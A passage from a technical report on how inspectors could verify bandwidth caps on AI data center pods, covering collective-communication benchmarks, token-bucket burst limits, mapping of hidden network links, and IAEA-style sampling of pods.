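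For this reason engineers test a range of sizes. One of Nvidia's standard examples starts at 8 bytes and doubles the payload until it reaches 8 gigabytes. The measured speed climbs at first and then levels off at the bandwidth. Hu and colleagues tested sixteen nodes of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, and found that the fastest method depended on the payload size. Between nodes, the quick-starting methods were faster below 64 kilobytes but much slower at gigabyte sizes. Rings were faster for large payloads and trees for small ones. In a tree, chips pass sums up to a root and the totals back down, which takes fewer transfers in a row than a ring when many chips take part.

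Under a strict cap, startup delay hardly matters at any payload size. At 1 Mb/s, the eight pods need 14 milliseconds to move even the 1 KB payload, a thousand times the startup delay. An inspector checking such a cap can therefore use small payloads, as long as they are larger than any burst the limiter allows.

### One gigabyte between eight pods

Each of the eight pods has to send 1.75 GB to complete an all-reduce of 1 GB. The table shows how long an all-reduce takes with payloads of 1 GB and 1 MB at the speeds relevant to the proposed caps.

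| Speed out of each pod | Time for 1 GB | Time for 1 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 35 milliseconds | about 0.1 milliseconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 14 seconds | 14 milliseconds |
| 10 Mb/s | 23 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| 1 Mb/s | 3.9 hours | 14 seconds |

Full speed is 400,000 times faster than a strict cap of 1 Mb/s, so an inspector could tell them apart even if the payload were poorly chosen, other traffic took half the network, and the bus bandwidth were off by a factor of two. With a cap of 1 Gb/s the gap is 400-fold, which is still wide enough if the payload is large. Accuracy matters more if the parties want to know whether a limiter set to 1 Mb/s is actually passing 2 Mb/s. In that case, whether the inspector counts chips or pods could change the answer.

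The default settings of nccl-tests suit fast networks. They use a 32 MB payload, with one warm-up run and twenty timed runs. For eight pods at 1 Mb/s, each run would take about eight minutes and the whole test almost three hours. A 1 MB payload would shorten the whole test to about five minutes.

### The slowest link sets the pace

A ring all-reduce can fail to reveal a fast undeclared link, which is a serious weakness in an inspection. Suppose seven of the eight links in the ring run at 1 Mb/s, but pod A has an undeclared cable to pod B that runs at 400 Gb/s. In each step, A sends its 125 MB piece to B in 2.5 milliseconds, while the other pods need about seventeen minutes to send theirs. The fast cable is idle almost the whole time because A can't send anything more until the pod behind it has delivered the next piece. The all-reduce still takes 3.9 hours, as if the link from A to B also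 ran at 1 Mb/s.

An all-reduce with a large payload shows the speed of the slowest link, while the inspector wants to know the speed of the fastest. The benchmark was designed to measure how long training would have to wait, which depends on the slowest link. If the result is fast, every link in the ring must be fast. But a single slow link is enough to produce a slow result, so the other links may still be fast.

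The ring also leaves most connections unused. Eight pods have 56 possible connections, counting each direction separately, and a ring uses eight of them. A fast cable between two pods that are not neighbors in the ring would carry no test traffic. Covering all 56 connections would take at least seven rings, and in each one a slow link could still keep the test from revealing a fast one.

The library does not always use a ring. It can also use a tree, which becomes a simple chain inside a node. *Snoopie* (2026) describes a tool that records and draws how much data each chip sends to each other chip. For an all-reduce on one eight-chip node, the drawing showed which method the library had used, because all the chips handled nearly equal amounts of data with a ring, while the two chips at the ends of the chain handled less with a tree. An inspector could use such a record to see which connections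 a test had used, but not how fast an unused connection might be.

### Testing pairs instead of groups

In a point-to-point test, one machine sends data to another, so the result describes the route between them and no third machine can slow it down. For the network between nodes, Nvidia's *Performance and tuning* recommends ib_write_bw, a program that writes data directly from one machine's memory into another's. An all-reduce with two participants measures much the same thing. The drawback is that testing every pair takes many tests, 28 for eight pods and 4,950 for a hundred.

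An all-to-all test might avoid this problem. Every participant sends a different piece of data to every other participant, so one test of eight pods uses all 56 connections. Developers use this pattern to route tokens between chips in mixture-of-experts models.

But the final figure from an all-to-all test can hide a fast link too. If pods A and B have a secret cable, their exchange finishes almost at once and frees a little of their limiters' capacity for their other traffic. The other six pods are no faster, and the test ends only when they finish, so the total time does not change. To find the cable, the inspector would have to time each of the 56 flows separately.

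Calabria and colleagues recommend a measure that would summarize those separate timings. It is called Jain's fairness index, and for flows with speeds x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> it is

(sum of all x)² ÷ (n × sum of all x²).

The index is 1 when all the flows are equally fast and falls toward 1/n when one flow is far faster than the rest. If one of the 56 flows ran at 400 Gb/s and the others shared capped connections, the index would be about 0.02. Engineers use the index to find unfair congestion, but inspectors could use it equally well to find a bypass. Looking for the fastest flow would also work and is easier to explain to diplomats.

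All-to-all can also run slowly for reasons unrelated to any cap. The engineer at D-Robotics found its throughput disappointing on a network where all-reduce did well. The error counters did not explain the result, and the remaining possible causes were the library's own communication pattern, the way the switches handled congestion, and missing software. Hu and colleagues observe that NCCL's basic operations suit rings and trees better than all-to-all. An inspector who relied on all-to-all alone might mistake poor software for a working limiter.

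Point-to-point tests give the best evidence of whether a particular connection exceeds a cap. All-reduce is most useful as a quick test for gross failures, such as a data center where nobody has switched on the limiters.

### How the library picks a route

Two machines may be connected by several routes, and the benchmark does not test them all. When it starts, NCCL detects the available hardware, maps the connections, and chooses the routes it estimates to be fastest. Inside a node, it uses NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, if available, rather than PCIe, the ordinary connection between a computer's components. Between nodes, it uses network cards that can write directly into another machine's memory if they are present, and otherwise uses standard internet-style connections, which involve extra copying.

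Settings on the machine can change these choices. Some Nvidia systems extend NVLink across several nodes, and setting the variable NCCL_MNNVL_ENABLE to 0 stops the library from using those links. NCCL_CROSS_NIC affects which network cards a ring may use. NCCL_PROTO can force the library to use its quick-starting method even for large payloads, which would cut the speed to between a quarter and a half of the maximum, according to Hu and colleagues' figures.

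None of this is suspicious in itself. CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing center that runs Alps, tells its users to install extra software and configure NCCL for the Alps network, and suggests running nccl-tests to check the setup. An inspector therefore can't wipe the host's settings and run the benchmark with the defaults, because on such a machine the defaults might not use the fast network.

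A wrong setting can make a network look slower than it is, but no setting can push data through a link faster than the link allows, so these errors favor the host. How much they matter depends on the cap. Forcing the wrong method reduces the measured speed by a factor of two to four, and sending the test over a slow management network, a separate network for administering the machines, might reduce it by a factor of several hundred. Such a network often runs at 1 Gb/s, so a misdirected test would look like a pass under a cap of 1 Gb/s but not under a cap of 1 Mb/s. A result of 1 Mb/s probably means that something really is limiting the route the library chose, but the test does not measure other routes.

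The library's map can also be out of date. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that NCCL builds the map once, at startup, and does not detect links that fail later. It probably also misses cables plugged in after startup. An inspector should therefore restart the benchmark before each test and keep the log of what the library detected. Recent versions of nccl-tests can also print which method the library used.

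### What healthy networks achieve

To recognize an abnormal result, an inspector needs to know how much results normally vary. The four network cards in the D-Robotics log reached 387, 387, 355 and 348 Gb/s when they ran at the same time. The slowest was about 10% below the fastest, but still about 350,000 times faster than a cap of 1 Mb/s. This is one engineer's log of one system, so it may not be typical. Repeated runs on the same hardware can be much more consistent. Within a node on Alps, Hu and colleagues found so little variation over twenty runs that they plotted only the median.

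Measurements of how speed varies across a whole cluster, or of how much a faulty link slows it, are hard to find in research from 2025 and 2026. The arithmetic of the ring gives a rough idea. If one of eight links drops from 400 to 200 Gb/s, an all-reduce of 1 GB takes 70 milliseconds instead of 35, even though the other seven links still run at full speed. Engineers care a great deal about such a loss, but it is tiny next to the effect of a cap. A fault would look like a cap of 1 Mb/s only if it cut a link to 1/400,000 of its speed and left it running steadily.

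Many faults stop the exchange altogether. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* lists several for NVLink, including mismatched software versions that make group operations fail with cryptic errors, and crashes in the program that manages the links. A benchmark that fails to run is not evidence that the cap works, so the host would have to repair the fault and the inspector would have to rerun the test.

### The IETF drafts

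The closest thing to a standard procedure is a set of three documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Calabria and colleagues, who work at Cisco, Huawei, Apple and a consulting firm, wrote all three. One defines the terms, and the other two are *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* and *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (both Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026). The documents are works in progress, and the IETF lists the training document as an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

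The training draft calls for all-reduce tests with payloads from 1 MB to 4 GB, groups of 8 to 1,024 chips, and at least 100 repetitions of each combination. Testers must report the average speed and its spread. They must also verify which method the library used, and a result without this information counts as incomplete. The inference draft has a point-to-point test with payloads from 64 KB to 1 GB. Testers run each trial for at least 60 seconds and repeat it at least twenty times.

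Two of the reporting rules would be especially useful in an inspection. One requires testers to state how much data actually crossed the network, preferably using counters on the network cards' ports, which settles the confusion between chips and pods. The other requires them to record transmission errors and links that drop out and return, which would help an inspector tell a faulty cable from a limiter.

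The drafts would need considerable changes before inspectors could use them. They cover only Ethernet, while many AI clusters use a competing technology called InfiniBand. Calabria and colleagues wrote them for laboratories, explicitly not for networks in use, and left others to decide what counts as a pass. The test sizes are also meant for a fast network. With eight pods behind limiters set to 1 Mb/s, 100 repetitions of the 4 GB all-reduce would take about 65 days.

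The training draft lets testers use a hardware traffic generator, a device that connects to the network's switches and produces test traffic itself. An inspector who brought one would depend less on the host's software, because the device doesn't need the host's copy of NCCL or its settings. But it would test the network only from the ports where the inspector connected it, so it could miss a cable that runs directly between two of the host's machines.

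## Running a test against a cap and mapping connections

Laboratory procedures assume that the tester controls the network, but in an inspection the network is in daily use and belongs to a host that may prefer low measured speeds. No published procedure appears to cover this case, so one has to be pieced together. The inspector would pick pods, the host would take them out of service, and the two sides would load software they had agreed on. The inspector would then measure the fast links inside each pod, try to send traffic across the pod's boundary faster than the cap allows, and compare the results with the limiter's counters.

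Network engineers already use fixed test software, run local tests before long-distance ones, and check results against a device's counters. The steps specific to an inspection, such as who picks the pods and where the receiving machine sits, come from reasoning about how the equipment works.

### Preparing the pods

The inspector should pick pods at random from a complete list, and only after arriving, because a host that chose the pods could offer ones with working limiters. It makes sense to add any pods whose limiters have had a software update since the last visit, because an update can reset a limiter. *SuperBench* (2024) describes the system Microsoft uses to test AI servers in its Azure cloud, where a cluster-wide software or firmware upgrade, which can slow down servers, is one of the events that trigger a test.

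The host then stops sending new user requests to the chosen pods and lets those in progress finish. Any remaining traffic would use up part of the cap and lower the measured speed. Azure keeps a stock of healthy spare servers to replace those it removes, and a host with a few spare pods could similarly keep serving its users.

The host also has to decide whether to leave the model in the chips' memory. Leaving it there puts test software on machines that hold some of the host's most valuable secrets. If the host clears it, the model must be reloaded afterwards, which is slow under a cap. The example pod in Lucid Computing's design serves a model of about 6 TB but has only 4 TB of fast storage, so the model would have to return through the limiter. That would take over 13 hours at 1 Gb/s and far longer under a stricter cap. A host that clears its pods needs permission to reload them at high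 speed, so a convenient time for an inspection is just before a permitted loading window.

Azure's engineers give every server the same disk image, a complete copy of the operating system, drivers and libraries, so that differences between software versions can't affect the results. An inspection could do the same. The image would have to include the host's network settings, and the inspector should ask about any settings that restrict which routes the software may use.

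### Measuring inside the pod first

A slow reading between pods could come from the limiter, a bad network card, or a setup mistake. To tell these apart, the inspector first runs the same program between two nodes in the same pod. If the program measures 380 Gb/s there and 1 Mb/s across the boundary, the cards and the software are evidently working.

*SuperBench* follows the same order, testing each server alone and removing the defective ones before testing servers together. When Azure's engineers tested more than 3,000 newly installed servers, about 10% failed at least one test. The test that caught the most, about 6%, had a server's network cards send data back to themselves. Many of these servers were only somewhat slow. That hardly matters to an inspector looking for a cap hundreds of thousands of times below full speed, for whom half the rated speed inside the pod would be good enough.

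The control has to use the network cards that lead out of the pod. In Lucid's example pod, NVLink connects all 72 chips, so the inspector would have to turn NVLink off for this measurement.

The limiter that Scher and Thiergart propose allows an even better control because it has a fast position. During a test, the inspector asks the host to switch the limiter to that position. The reading should jump from 1 Mb/s to near 400 Gb/s, then drop again when the host switches it back. If the reading stays low, something other than the limiter is slowing the traffic. If it is high in both positions, the limiter has failed or the traffic is going around it.

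### Pushing traffic across the boundary

Next, the inspector sends data out of the pod at several times the capped rate and counts how much arrives. The inspector then repeats the test in the other direction, and finally in both directions at once. Each direction needs its own result because the limits may differ, and Scher and Thiergart suggest setting them separately. For example, a pod that mostly generates long answers produces text slowly, so it can work with a very low outward limit.

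A test between two pods can miss a failed limiter, because traffic from pod A to pod B passes through both pods' limiters and the slower one sets the speed. If A's limiter has failed but B's works, the inspector still measures 1 Mb/s. The inspector can avoid this by placing the receiving machine outside every pod, with no limiter in front of it. Alternatively, pod A can send to ten other pods at once. Their limiters together admit 10 Mb/s, so a total of 10 Mb/s instead of 1 Mb/s would show that A's limiter has failed.

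The number of network cards matters too. Azure's H100 servers have eight network cards each, so a pod of 128 chips built from them would have 128 cards. If a technician limited each card to 1 Mb/s instead of limiting the pod as a whole, a test of one card would read 1 Mb/s, but the pod could send 128 Mb/s, more than the 105 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate a pod would need for low-communication training. *Traffic Management Benchmarking* (Constantine and Krishnan, 2015), a guide to testing devices that limit network traffic, has testers measure one port alone and then load all the ports together. The second measurement would expose this mistake.

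Constantine and Krishnan's guide distinguishes between two kinds of limiter. A shaper holds excess traffic in a queue and releases it at the permitted rate, while a policer may discard it. Ordinary internet connections use the protocol TCP, which slows down when data goes missing, so a TCP test through a policer can measure a speed well below the rate the policer allows. For policers, the guide recommends traffic that does not react to losses, which the free program iperf can generate.

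Software of this kind becomes unreliable at high speeds, and Constantine and Krishnan recommend dedicated hardware from about 1 Gb/s upward. This matters less for a cap test, because a laptop that can send only 5 Gb/s can still show that a 400 Gb/s link carries more than 1 Gb/s, even though it can't measure the link's full speed.

### Bursts and averaging windows

Limiters usually allow short bursts above the cap, so a compliant pod can appear to exceed it in a short test. The usual mechanism is a token bucket, which holds up to B bytes' worth of tokens and refills at r bytes per second. Each byte sent uses one byte's worth. After a quiet period the bucket is full, so the sender can transmit B bytes at the port's full speed before slowing to r. *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) gives the standard definition, which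 also includes a peak rate.

In a test lasting T seconds, at most B + rT bytes can pass. Dividing by T gives the highest average speed that a compliant pod can show:

highest reading = r + B ÷ T, or the speed of the port if that is lower.

Lucid's cap of 1 Gb/s averaged over 60 seconds allows 7.5 GB per minute. A 400 Gb/s port can pass that much in 0.15 seconds. If the limiter is a token bucket that holds 7.5 GB, the readings depend heavily on the length of the test.

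| Length of test | Highest reading from a compliant pod |
|---|---|
| 0.15 seconds | 400 Gb/s |
| 1 second | 61 Gb/s |
| 10 seconds | 7 Gb/s |
| 1 minute | 2 Gb/s |
| 10 minutes | 1.1 Gb/s |
| 1 hour | 1.02 Gb/s |

A ten-minute test therefore measures at most 10% above the cap. Constantine and Krishnan recommend runs of at least 60 seconds, repeated at least ten times, or at least ten minutes in total. If the runs are back to back, the first could measure 2 Gb/s and the other nine would measure 1 Gb/s, because the first would have emptied the bucket.

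The parties would also need to define "averaged over 60 seconds", which Lucid does not do. If the limiter starts a new count every calendar minute, a pod can send 7.5 GB just before the minute ends and another 7.5 GB just after, for a total of 15 GB in a third of a second. That would breach a limit that applies to any 60-second period. A token bucket of 7.5 GB would also breach that limit, because it lets 15 GB through in the first minute.

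Burst allowances could also distort the small all-reduce tests that suit a cap of 1 Mb/s. With the same 60-second allowance, the bucket would hold 7.5 MB. In an all-reduce of 1 MB among eight pods, each pod sends 1.75 MB, so the first four runs would finish at full speed. The average measured speed over twenty runs would be about 27% above the cap.

The inspector can measure the allowance as well as the rate. Kanuparthy and Dovrolis did this for home internet connections in *ShaperProbe*. Their program sends data at the link's full speed for up to 60 seconds, records the arrival rate every 0.3 seconds, and looks for a sudden drop. One typical Comcast plan gave users 3.5 Mb/s for the first 5 MB or so and then 1 Mb/s. In 200 laboratory trials, the program detected the limiter every time and estimated its settings accurately. It can't measure the allowance if other traffic has already used it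 up, which is another reason to take pods out of service first.

TCP connections start slowly and then speed up, so a test that ends too early will also tend to underestimate the speed, as *Internet Speed Measurement* (2019) warns. A ten-minute test makes both errors small.

A generous burst allowance does little to help training get around the cap. The bucket refills only at the capped rate, so a pod can use bursts to send data sooner but not to send more over a week.

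### Using known traffic to check the counters

After each test, the inspector compares the amount of data that arrived with the amount the limiter recorded, as Constantine and Krishnan recommend. They note that many devices update their counters only every 10 seconds or more, so the inspector should compare totals after the test has ended. Small differences are normal, because some counters include the addressing information attached to each packet.

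Sending a known amount of data shows whether the counters record it. This check may be more useful than the speed reading itself, because inspectors visit for a few days and have to rely on the counters between visits.

An inspector could test the prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin by sending known amounts of data. The prototype has one alarm for speeds above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour, so sending 0.7 MB/s for an hour, or 2.5 GB in total, should set off only the second. Sending 100 MB over the management network should raise the recorded total by 100 MB, but in this prototype it would not, because the program counts only traffic on the main network card and inside the node. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would have the host attest that the monitoring covers every link between nodes, and the inspector can test that statement by sending a known amount of data over each link in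 turn.

Inspectors could test more elaborate monitors the same way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the time and a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving a data center. The host must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. An inspector who sends a known file through the gateway can calculate the fingerprint in advance and look for it in the record.

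### Fast windows and other exceptions

An inspector who compared a month's total traffic with the cap would wrongly accuse many compliant hosts. If a pod loads Llama in a fast window every 48 hours, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, its incoming traffic averages about 37 Mb/s, or 37 times the cap. The counters therefore have to record traffic in these windows separately, and the agreement should limit how much data may enter during each one.

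Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction, whereas training needs both. The parties could therefore build a limiter whose fast position speeds up only incoming data and the short acknowledgments the pod has to send back. The inspector would then test outgoing data with the switch in the fast position and expect a slow result.

Hosts might also ask for permanent exceptions. Calabria and colleagues describe serving systems in which some machines process users' prompts and others generate the answers. After processing a long prompt, a machine has to send several gigabytes of intermediate results to a machine that generates answers. Even one gigabyte would take more than two hours at 1 Mb/s. A host with such a system could put both kinds of machines in the same pod or ask for a fast link between two pods. But for training, two pods with a fast link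 between them are one larger pod, so the inspector would have to test the boundary around the pair.

### When the right result is no connection

Under Lucid's design, pods accept only requests that come through the random router, so a direct test between two pods should fail to connect. A mistake such as a mistyped address would produce the same result, so the inspector first has to show that both machines are working. Each could do this by answering an ordinary request sent through the router.

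The speed cap is harder to test in this design. Lucid's design allows pods only to answer inference requests, and installing a benchmark would mean opening them in a way it forbids. Ordinary requests can't fill the outward connection. The cap is 125 MB/s, and Lucid estimates that a busy pod sends out only 1–2 MB/s of text, or about 10 MB/s when it returns long lists of numbers. Filling one pod's inward connection is also impractical, because the router spreads requests over at least 100 pods.

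A simpler method would be to connect two test devices, one on each side of the limiter, and send traffic between them. This measures the limiter without using the host's machines or software.

The inspector could also check whether the router picks pods at random. If pods reported their identity, 10,000 requests to a group of 100 pods should reach each pod about 100 times, and nearly all the counts should fall between 70 and 130. Lucid may let an overloaded pod drop out of the pool for about 10 seconds, so the actual counts would vary somewhat more.

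### Mapping 1,000 pods

Data can bypass a limiter that works correctly, so the inspector needs a map of which machines can reach which others to look for such routes. Standard tools produce a first version in minutes. On InfiniBand networks, a program called ibnetdiscover lists the switches, cards and links it can find, and many Ethernet switches report which devices they are connected to. But these tools depend on responses from the host's equipment, so the map might omit a switch that someone had set not to respond.

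The alternative is to test every pair of pods. A data center with 1,000 pods has 499,500 pairs, which would take 347 days at one minute each. *SuperBench* tests many pairs at once, using a round-robin tournament schedule. With four pods, A tests with B while C tests with D. In the next round A tests with C and B with D, and in the last A tests with D and B with C. A thousand pods need 999 rounds, or about 17 hours, and every pod is out of service the whole time.

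*SuperBench* gives a price of about $4 per chip-hour for renting A100 chips from Azure. At that price, 17 hours on 1,000 pods of 128 chips would cost almost $9 million. Newer chips have different prices, but a single visit would still be expensive.

*SuperBench* also has a quick version that takes one round for each level of the network. It pairs servers under the same switch, then servers under neighboring switches, and so on up to the top. This works well for finding a broken switch, but it would probably miss a secret cable. On a three-level network, it would test 1,500 of the 499,500 pairs, which gives a 0.3% chance of testing the two pods that share the cable.

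Even a test of every pair of pods might miss the cable, because the test has to use the right network cards. The data center has 128,000 cards, 128 in each pod.

| What the inspector tests, at one minute per pair | Pairs | One at a time | In parallel rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick version, three levels | 1,500 | 25 hours | 3 minutes |
| Every pair of pods | 499,500 | 347 days | 17 hours |
| Every pair of network cards | 8.2 billion | 15,600 years | 89 days |

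Testing every pair of cards isn't feasible, but a cable needs a port at each end, and there are only 128,000 card ports to check. The inspector could list every port with a cable in it, compare the list with the host's declared wiring, and follow any cable that doesn't match. The inspector would then focus speed tests on connections that look odd.

Testing only whether pods can reach each other takes much less time than measuring how fast they communicate. Even at 1 Mb/s, a pod can send a 100-byte message to each of the other 999 in under a second. This test may be enough under Lucid's design, where every attempt should fail. Where pods are allowed to communicate slowly, the inspector learns little from it, because every pod will reply through its limiter.

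### Storage and management networks

AI data centers usually have several networks, and a test on one does not cover the others. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes three in the company's newest system. One connects chips to form a single large computer, one connects racks and data centers, and one brings in data from outside. Operators typically add a separate management network.

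Two pods with no connection to each other can still exchange data if both can use the same storage system, because one can write a file and the other can read it. A pairwise test would not detect this route, so the inspector would have to write a file from one pod, read it from another, and time the whole exchange. For Llama, a compressed update of the kind Scher and Thiergart consider is about 8 GB, an ordinary file size.

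If each of a pod's 16 nodes has a 1 Gb/s management connection, together they can carry 16 Gb/s, or 16,000 times a cap of 1 Mb/s. The host could put the management network behind the limiter as well.

The level at which the inspector tests also matters. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that traffic between machines can stay on the lower levels of a network. A tap captures traffic at its own level and traffic headed to higher levels, but it can miss traffic that stays below. Likewise, test devices connected at the top of the network can't detect a shortcut between two pods that share a switch further down. Baker and colleagues, who would rely on taps, also require checks that no significant amount of data leaves by other channels.

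### Networks that can change in seconds

A map of connections is accurate only at the moment of the test, because many operators can rearrange their networks without moving a cable. TechIntelPro's *Netris Extends AI Network Automation to NVIDIA BlueField DPUs* describes software that controls a data center's switches and BlueField cards (network cards with their own processors) as one system. A cloud company can use it to assign each customer as little as one chip and to isolate customers from one another. Two machines that can't communicate during a test may be able to later that day if the company assigns them to the same customer.

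Optical circuit switches can change the physical path too. They use small mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another, so they can change the connections between racks in well under a second. Google uses them to join racks of its own AI chips. Operators have good reasons to rearrange a network, such as routing around a broken rack, so a change since the last inspection is not suspicious in itself. A host might also make changes just for an inspection, but that is a separate problem.

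The best protection is probably to place the limiter between the pod and anything that can be rearranged. If every fiber leaving the pod goes through the limiter before it reaches a switch, the switch settings don't affect the cap. The agreement must then define a pod by its hardware, such as the machines in certain racks. If a pod is just a group in the host's software, an operator can enlarge it by editing a file.

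If the limiter can't go there, the inspector could save a copy of the network settings with every test and ask for a log of later changes. The log would come from the host's own software, so the inspector would still need to repeat the test at unpredictable times.

### Downtime, foreign code and leaks

Testing a few pods costs very little. Three ten-minute tests take half an hour, and preparation might bring the total to two hours per pod. For twenty pods of 128 chips, testing would cost about $21,000 at the same Azure price. Cost becomes a serious objection only if the inspector wants a complete map. Azure's engineers faced a similar choice between full and selective testing. In a 30-day simulation, running every test each time took about 100 hours per server, while choosing tests based on each server's risk took 8 hours and prevented nearly as many failures.

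Confidentiality is probably the bigger obstacle. One advantage of bandwidth caps, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that inspectors don't need to see the host's algorithms, data or model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model). Running test software inside a pod gives up some of that advantage. The host may fear that the software will copy the weights or leave something behind, and the inspector may fear that the host has altered the software to report low speeds.

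Publishing the source code would help with both concerns. Each side could compile the program and check that the resulting files are identical. The inspector could then choose one of several copies at random for the test and take another home to examine. But drivers and firmware are harder to check, since chip makers keep some of their code secret.

The test traffic could carry stolen data. Scher and Thiergart mention early research suggesting that model weights can be compressed to about 1 bit per parameter, which would shrink Llama to about 50 GB. A ten-minute test at 1 Gb/s moves 75 GB, and a test with the switch in the fast position moves 50 GB every second. A ten-minute test at 1 Mb/s moves only 75 MB, so it is much less of a worry.

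To prevent such a leak, the two sides could agree on a formula that generates the filler data. The receiving device would check the data against the formula and then delete the data. The device would stay in the data center after the inspection, and the inspector would leave with only the measured speeds.

Both sides would have to trust that device. The same problem arises with Lucid's limiters and routers, and Lucid suggests that the two sides design them together from ordinary parts and open standards. Alternatively, each side could build its own limiter, and the host would install the two in series so all traffic passes through both. Each side could also supply a test device to measure the same traffic, and any difference between their readings would need an explanation.

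The host may also object to the map because it shows how many chips the host has and how they are arranged. The inspector could limit what the map reveals by recording pods under code numbers and keeping the full wiring list on site.

Many hosts would probably accept test devices on either side of the limiter much more readily than foreign software in their pods. Those devices would detect a broken limiter, a wrong setting or a forgotten switch. They would not detect a hidden cable, so the inspector would still need to run software on at least a few machines or examine the wiring by hand.

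## How far a sample of machines represents the data center

Testing twenty pods takes little effort, but a large data center has hundreds more. What the inspector can conclude about the rest depends on how the inspector chose the twenty, how many faulty pods would amount to a serious violation, and how long until the next visit. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with containers of uranium. Their methods apply well to broken limiters but less well to hidden cables.

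### The chance of drawing a faulty pod

Call a pod faulty if it can exceed its cap, whether by accident or by design, and let p be the share of pods that are faulty. A pod drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n pods are all sound is that number multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of drawing at least one faulty pod is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how a host might smuggle data past network taps. It gives this formula for inspecting data center hardware. The table shows how many pods the inspector has to test to reach each of three confidence levels.

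| Share of pods that are faulty | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the inspector draws pods randomly and independently, and that the test always exposes a faulty pod.

Inspectors need a complete list of pods to draw a random sample, because they can never select a pod that is missing from the list. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that data centers file inventories of their hardware, including networking equipment, modeled on the lists of nuclear material that countries submit. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such inventories.

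The draws are not quite independent in a real data center, because each sound pod the inspector sets aside makes the next one slightly more likely to be faulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a formula that allows for this. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives the number of items to test as

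N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>),

where N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones, and β is the chance of missing them all that the inspector will accept. An older manual, by the IAEA (1982), works through the case of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers of 20 kg of uranium each. A thief who wanted 1,500 kg would have to empty 75 containers, and inspectors who test 470 have a 95% chance of opening at least one of them.

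This formula is also an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it overestimates the required sample by at most three items in cases that matter to nuclear inspectors. The simpler formula can be further off. If 10 pods out of 1,000 are faulty, it gives a sample of 299, but 258 tests are enough. If one pod out of 100 is faulty, the inspector has to test 95 of the 100.

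The IAEA distinguishes the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of recognizing it, because a test can miss defects. If a speed test detects only half of the faulty pods it is used on, a site with 10% faulty pods is as hard to detect as a site with 5% would be with a perfect test, and the required sample rises from 29 pods to 59. If the host can make every faulty pod appear sound during a test, no sample is large enough.

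Compliant pods may also fail the test, perhaps because of a burst allowance or a permitted loading window. If 1% of them do, an inspector who tests 299 pods at a fully compliant site has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The inspector should therefore repeat any failed test before accusing the host.

If all n sampled pods pass, the inspector can use the same formula to say with 95% confidence that less than about 3/n of the site's pods were faulty. For twenty pods the exact limit is 14%, so as many as 140 pods in a site of 1,000 could still be faulty. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) similarly warns its inspectors that sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent". A confidence level of 95% also does not mean a 95% chance that the host is complying, because that chance also depends on how likely the host was to cheat in the first place.

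### Why links are harder to sample than machines

An inspector can find a broken limiter by testing the pod behind it, as long as the receiving machine is outside every pod. The inspector can find a hidden cable only by sending test traffic between the two pods it connects. If the inspector tests only among sampled pods, the sample has to include both of those pods.

Suppose 10% of the pods belong to one hidden network in which any member can reach any other. The inspector needs to draw at least two members, and the chance of that is

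1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> − n × p × (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>.

The last term removes the cases in which the sample contains exactly one member. For a 95% chance, the sample has to grow from 29 pods to 46. Those 46 pods form 1,035 pairs, and the inspector has to test them all, since any one of them could be the pair that exposes the network.

A single hidden network is also easier to detect than many small ones. If the same 100 faulty pods in a site of 1,000 form 50 separate pairs, each joined by its own cable, a sample of 46 has only about a 10% chance of including both ends of any cable. The inspector would need to sample about 240 pods, and run almost 29,000 pair tests, for a 95% chance. Pairs are of limited use for training a large model, but a host could set them up first and connect them to one another later.

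Alternatively, the inspector can draw 29 pods and test each against every other pod. The tests can then detect a hidden cable even if only one of the pods it connects is among the 29, whatever shape the hidden network has. In a site of 1,000 pods, this takes about 28,600 pair tests. At one minute per test, with many tests running at once, the 29 pods would be out of service for about 17 hours and every other pod for about half an hour. Testing every pair would take just as long but keep all 1,000 pods out of service throughout.

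Inspectors who trace the cables by hand don't have to test pairs, and 29 pods with 128 network cards each have only 3,712 ports to check. In the search for hidden links, a random sample of pods is therefore probably more useful for choosing where to examine the wiring than where to run speed tests.

### The smallest violation that matters

All these numbers depend on p, which the inspector does not know. The parties have to decide how large a violation they want to catch, and that determines the sample size. The IAEA faced a similar decision in the 1970s. According to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group concluded that the agency had to quantify how much material matters, how quickly inspectors should notice a loss, the chance of noticing it, and the chance of a false alarm.

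The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" as the amount, which is roughly what a country might need for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). AI has no agreed equivalent, but a natural candidate is the smallest number of uncapped pods that could complete a prohibited training run in the time available.

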